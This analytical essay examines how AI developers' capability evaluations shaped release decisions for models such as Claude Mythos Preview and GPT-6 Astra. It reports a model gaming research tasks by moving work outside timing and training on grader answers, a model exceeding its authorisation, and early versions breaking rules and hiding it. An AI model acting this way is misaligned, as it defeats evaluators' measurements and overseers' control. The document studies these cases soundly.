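In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. Outsiders have no reliable figure for its training compute, so the only public baseline is the trend over time. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of the eight frontier models it had released up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of 13.6 points a year on its own capability index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

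The index, which Anthropic calls the AECI, uses the same kind of formula as Epoch AI's index but adds many unpublished benchmarks. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so AECI values can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic calculated a slope ratio:

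1. It took the highest-scoring configuration of each model and dropped any model that didn't beat all its predecessors.
2. It chose one of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint.
3. It fitted one line to the period before the breakpoint and another to the period after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one.

The slope after the breakpoint is between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the breakpoint is placed. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

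An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. An index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a company's previous two models, released three months apart, are both on the trend. Its newest model scores 8 points more than the one before it. For simplicity, each late slope is the points gained divided by the time taken.

| Breakpoint | Points gained since then | Ratio if the newest model comes out two months after the last | Ratio if it comes out three months after |
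|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Model before that | 11.75 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

All four ratios describe the same model with the same score. Delaying the release by one month, perhaps for legal checks or marketing, would cut the highest ratio by a third. The real dates raise the same problem. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, less than three weeks after Opus 4.6 came out.

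Anthropic also reports that the index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks and that few of them are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index as it would have stood at earlier release dates, the upward bend remained but its size varied a lot. The index is good evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend, but a single high point can't distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting speed-up, so it is poor evidence about the new rate of progress.

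The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the trend. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and in its card Anthropic put it 1.0 point above the old line, less than a month ahead. This couldn't reduce the slope ratio, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a frontier model. Nine days was also far too short to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

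The comparison is more useful for testing calendar time as a predictor. A forecast from release dates would have put the two models about a third of a point apart, but the actual gap was about 4.5 points, or four months of ordinary progress. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the jump to the larger size of Mythos Preview. If that is right, a forecast from compute would have predicted much of the jump, and the model would have surprised only people who forecast from release dates. Anthropic instead credits specific advances by its human researchers. It gave the details to external reviewers but not to the public, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

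### The research threshold: saturated tests and staff experience

The bend in the trend mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The acceleration has to come from AI doing the research, so faster progress caused by more staff or chips doesn't count.

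Anthropic had a set of automated research tasks for ruling this out. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research. The results for five tasks were:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mark, in equivalent human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
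| Speeding up language model training | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on every task, but Anthropic did not use these results in its decision. Recent models had all reached nearly every pass mark, and doing so doesn't prove that a model can run a research programme. The tasks could still rank models, but they no longer provided evidence of whether a model had crossed the threshold. Even if adding the task scores to compute and scaling trends had greatly improved predictions of other benchmark results, that would not have helped Anthropic decide.

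Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used it every day and found that it was far from able to replace them, especially senior staff. The official responsible for the policy made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding. Its reported weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks and checking its own work.

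Anthropic published several examples of the model's failures. In one, a user found four errors in a tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking for a fact-check. In another, after making a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a faster time by chance. Anthropic chose these examples from internal complaints, so they show what kinds of mistakes the model made but not how often.

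A separate argument concerned speed. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (a geometric mean). Anthropic argued that research also needs compute for experiments, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one reported. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity,

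progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e

then a fortyfold gain that doubles progress implies e = 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by about 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate was that a fourfold gain would speed progress up by about 1.75 times, which implies e = 0.40. On his figure, a productivity gain of 5.6 times would be enough to reach the threshold. Whether the model was far below the threshold or quite close to it therefore depended on an exponent that no benchmark measures.

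Anthropic said it held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Staff experience added evidence that compute, trends and saturated tests could not, because it covered long, vague work that nobody had turned into a scored task. But outsiders can't repeat it, and the staff work for a company with an interest in the answer. External testers provided a partial check using an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but failed to finish, partly for lack of time. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four insights.

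Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied strong filters and access controls. A firmer answer would have been worth little because it could hardly have changed these safeguards, as in the release example when every result leads to the same choice. The judgement mattered more for novel weapons, and it relied on experts and on trials with biology PhDs. No participant produced a plan without critical flaws, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons.

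### The cyber evidence and the restricted release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Standard benchmarks were of limited use here too. The model solved all 35 Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

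The decisive evidence was Anthropic's finding that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. External testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed a similar exercise on industrial equipment. These exercises left out active defenders, but the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could generate, so the failures don't establish an upper limit on its ability.

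Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its capability index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal, for two reasons. Several outside tests used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the first benchmarks used in the comparison had nearly saturated. The gap became clear only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A benchmark can saturate well below 100%, because some of its tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

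The model's lead of 7 months on cyber tests is not much larger than its lead of about 5 months on Anthropic's general index, and 5 months is well within the cyber estimate's interval of 3 to 13 months. The comparison is rough because the two trend lines cover different models. Still, someone who knew the general score could have guessed that the model would be unusually good at hacking. They could not have known from that score whether it could break into major browsers, and Anthropic's decision depended on that.

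Anthropic says that the evaluation led it to limit access to selected organisations that maintain important software, and that its safety policy did not require this restriction. Those organisations then disclosed far more vulnerabilities than usual.

The trend was still useful for estimating how long a restriction could protect anyone. On the old trend, frontier models would have caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months later. Starting from GPT-5.5's level, ordinary progress would have taken about four months. Defenders therefore had a head start of several months at most, which Anthropic could not have learned from a test result alone.

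For its later releases, Anthropic relied on comparisons with models it had already assessed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat rival models on several benchmarks but trailed Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company as saying that it had added safeguards to detect and block high-risk hacking requests, partly to learn how to release stronger models more broadly. In May, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that the risks of deploying it remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, a model from June.

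The release of Fable 5 is the clearest example of a decision that compute could not have settled. Anthropic released the same new model in two forms, so no compute threshold could have separated them. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

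### Elicitation and cheating

Elicitation affected Anthropic's results too. When asked to speed up a low-level program, Opus 4.6 reached 190 times the original speed with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard scaffold. An evaluator who compared the two models using different scaffolds could therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

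Simple mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic discovered that its test software had limited the text models could take in at once to 200,000 tokens, even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores did not affect its earlier decisions. Anthropic admits that oversights found late in its evaluation process had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

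Cheating inflates scores. Mythos Preview cheated on the research tasks in two new ways. In the training task, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check every top score.

Excluding attempts in which a model cheated still involves a guess about whether it could have solved those tasks honestly. If it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly, excluding those attempts overstates its capability. Counting them as failures can understate its capability, because it may have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes measures willingness to cheat along with skill.

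METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the treatment of cheating can change the result. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours, at least 24 times as long, if it counts as success. Because horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress.

METR's judgement that none of the figures is robust follows from how much they differ across the three treatments of cheating, so it holds whichever treatment a reader prefers. Whether the choice of treatment would affect a release decision depends on the developer's danger threshold. If the threshold were eight hours, the model would be above it under all three treatments. If it were a 40-hour working week, the model would be below it with cheating counted as failure, but above it with cheating counted as success or left out (71 hours). The developer would then have to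 decide how to treat cheating before it could use the result.

Extending the trend in earlier time horizons does not reveal this problem, because it assumes that later models will attempt the tasks as intended. The cheating was also a finding in itself, since a company that plans to let a model work unsupervised for days has good reason to care that it looks for hidden answers, whatever its time horizon.

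### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's policy has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. A Critical test result that could have stopped a project under the 2023 policy might only add precautions under the later version. The 2023 policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) quotes, allowed further development only if a model scored High or lower with its safeguards in place. The later version lets OpenAI continue developing a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

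The decision also depends on how people judge the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level, and OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It began a limited release two days later and, according to Axios, kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Astra's general ability was close to the trend. Epoch AI gave it 167 on the public index, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released about 13 months earlier, and the index had recently been rising by 14 or 15 points a year.

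Mythos Preview had been well above its developer's trend, but Astra reached a danger threshold without a comparable jump. A developer that ran extra tests only after a surprising general score could have missed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI could have forecast roughly when a model this capable would arrive, but someone still had to find out what such a model could do to real systems. The designation did not stop the release, but it affected who could use which capabilities and under what safeguards.

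Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

That is a failure of behaviour, which compute doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues found that training compute was almost unrelated to how well models resist jailbreaks, and there is even less reason to expect a FLOP total to show whether an agent stays within its permissions. OpenAI could not have learned how often GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority even from a perfect forecast of every capability benchmark. If the report is accurate, this is the strongest case of a test supplying information that the baseline predictors lacked and changing a decision. But the evidence comes from press reports, which don't establish whether OpenAI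 had other reasons to wait.

Capability still affects how much such behaviour matters. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. The expected harm is

expected harm = number of incidents × average harm per incident

If a new model has half as many incidents but each does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. A stronger model may also get harder tasks, wider access and less supervision.

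Rare misbehaviour is difficult to find before release. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company, because early signs in training suggested it would be very capable. Staff later saw early versions break rules and try to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A one-day review could easily miss behaviour this rare unless it concentrated on situations likely to provoke it.

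### Evidence that developers choose to publish

All of these cases depend heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. Anthropic chose which benchmarks to include in its index, which failures to describe and which research details to keep private. It stopped reporting some saturated tasks because they no longer distinguished recent models, which is reasonable but makes later cards harder to compare with earlier ones. It also admitted bugs and falling confidence, which counts in its favour because a company trying only to look safe would probably have left them out.

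The choice of cases is also biased. A company that withholds a model after an alarming test makes news, but one that finds nothing unusual and releases its model as planned gets little attention. There may be hundreds of uneventful tests for each one that changed a decision. Some tests that did change a decision may also go unreported, because a developer might quietly retrain a model after a bad result and publish only the final scores. Outsiders can't count either kind of case, so the famous ones can't show how often evaluations matter.

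The reason a developer gives for a release decision may not be the one that decided it. Anthropic might have restricted Mythos Preview even without its findings on browsers and operating systems, because it already expected the model to be very capable. OpenAI might have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons. To know what a test contributed, an outsider would need a record of the company's plans before it saw the result.

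Later events can't fully settle this either. Sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. That suggests a model about as skilled as the early Mythos checkpoint could be released without catastrophe, but releasing the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners might have caused one. If Fable 5 never contributes to a serious attack, its safeguards may have worked, or the underlying model may have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared. Anthropic could find out which only by releasing the model to everyone without safeguards.
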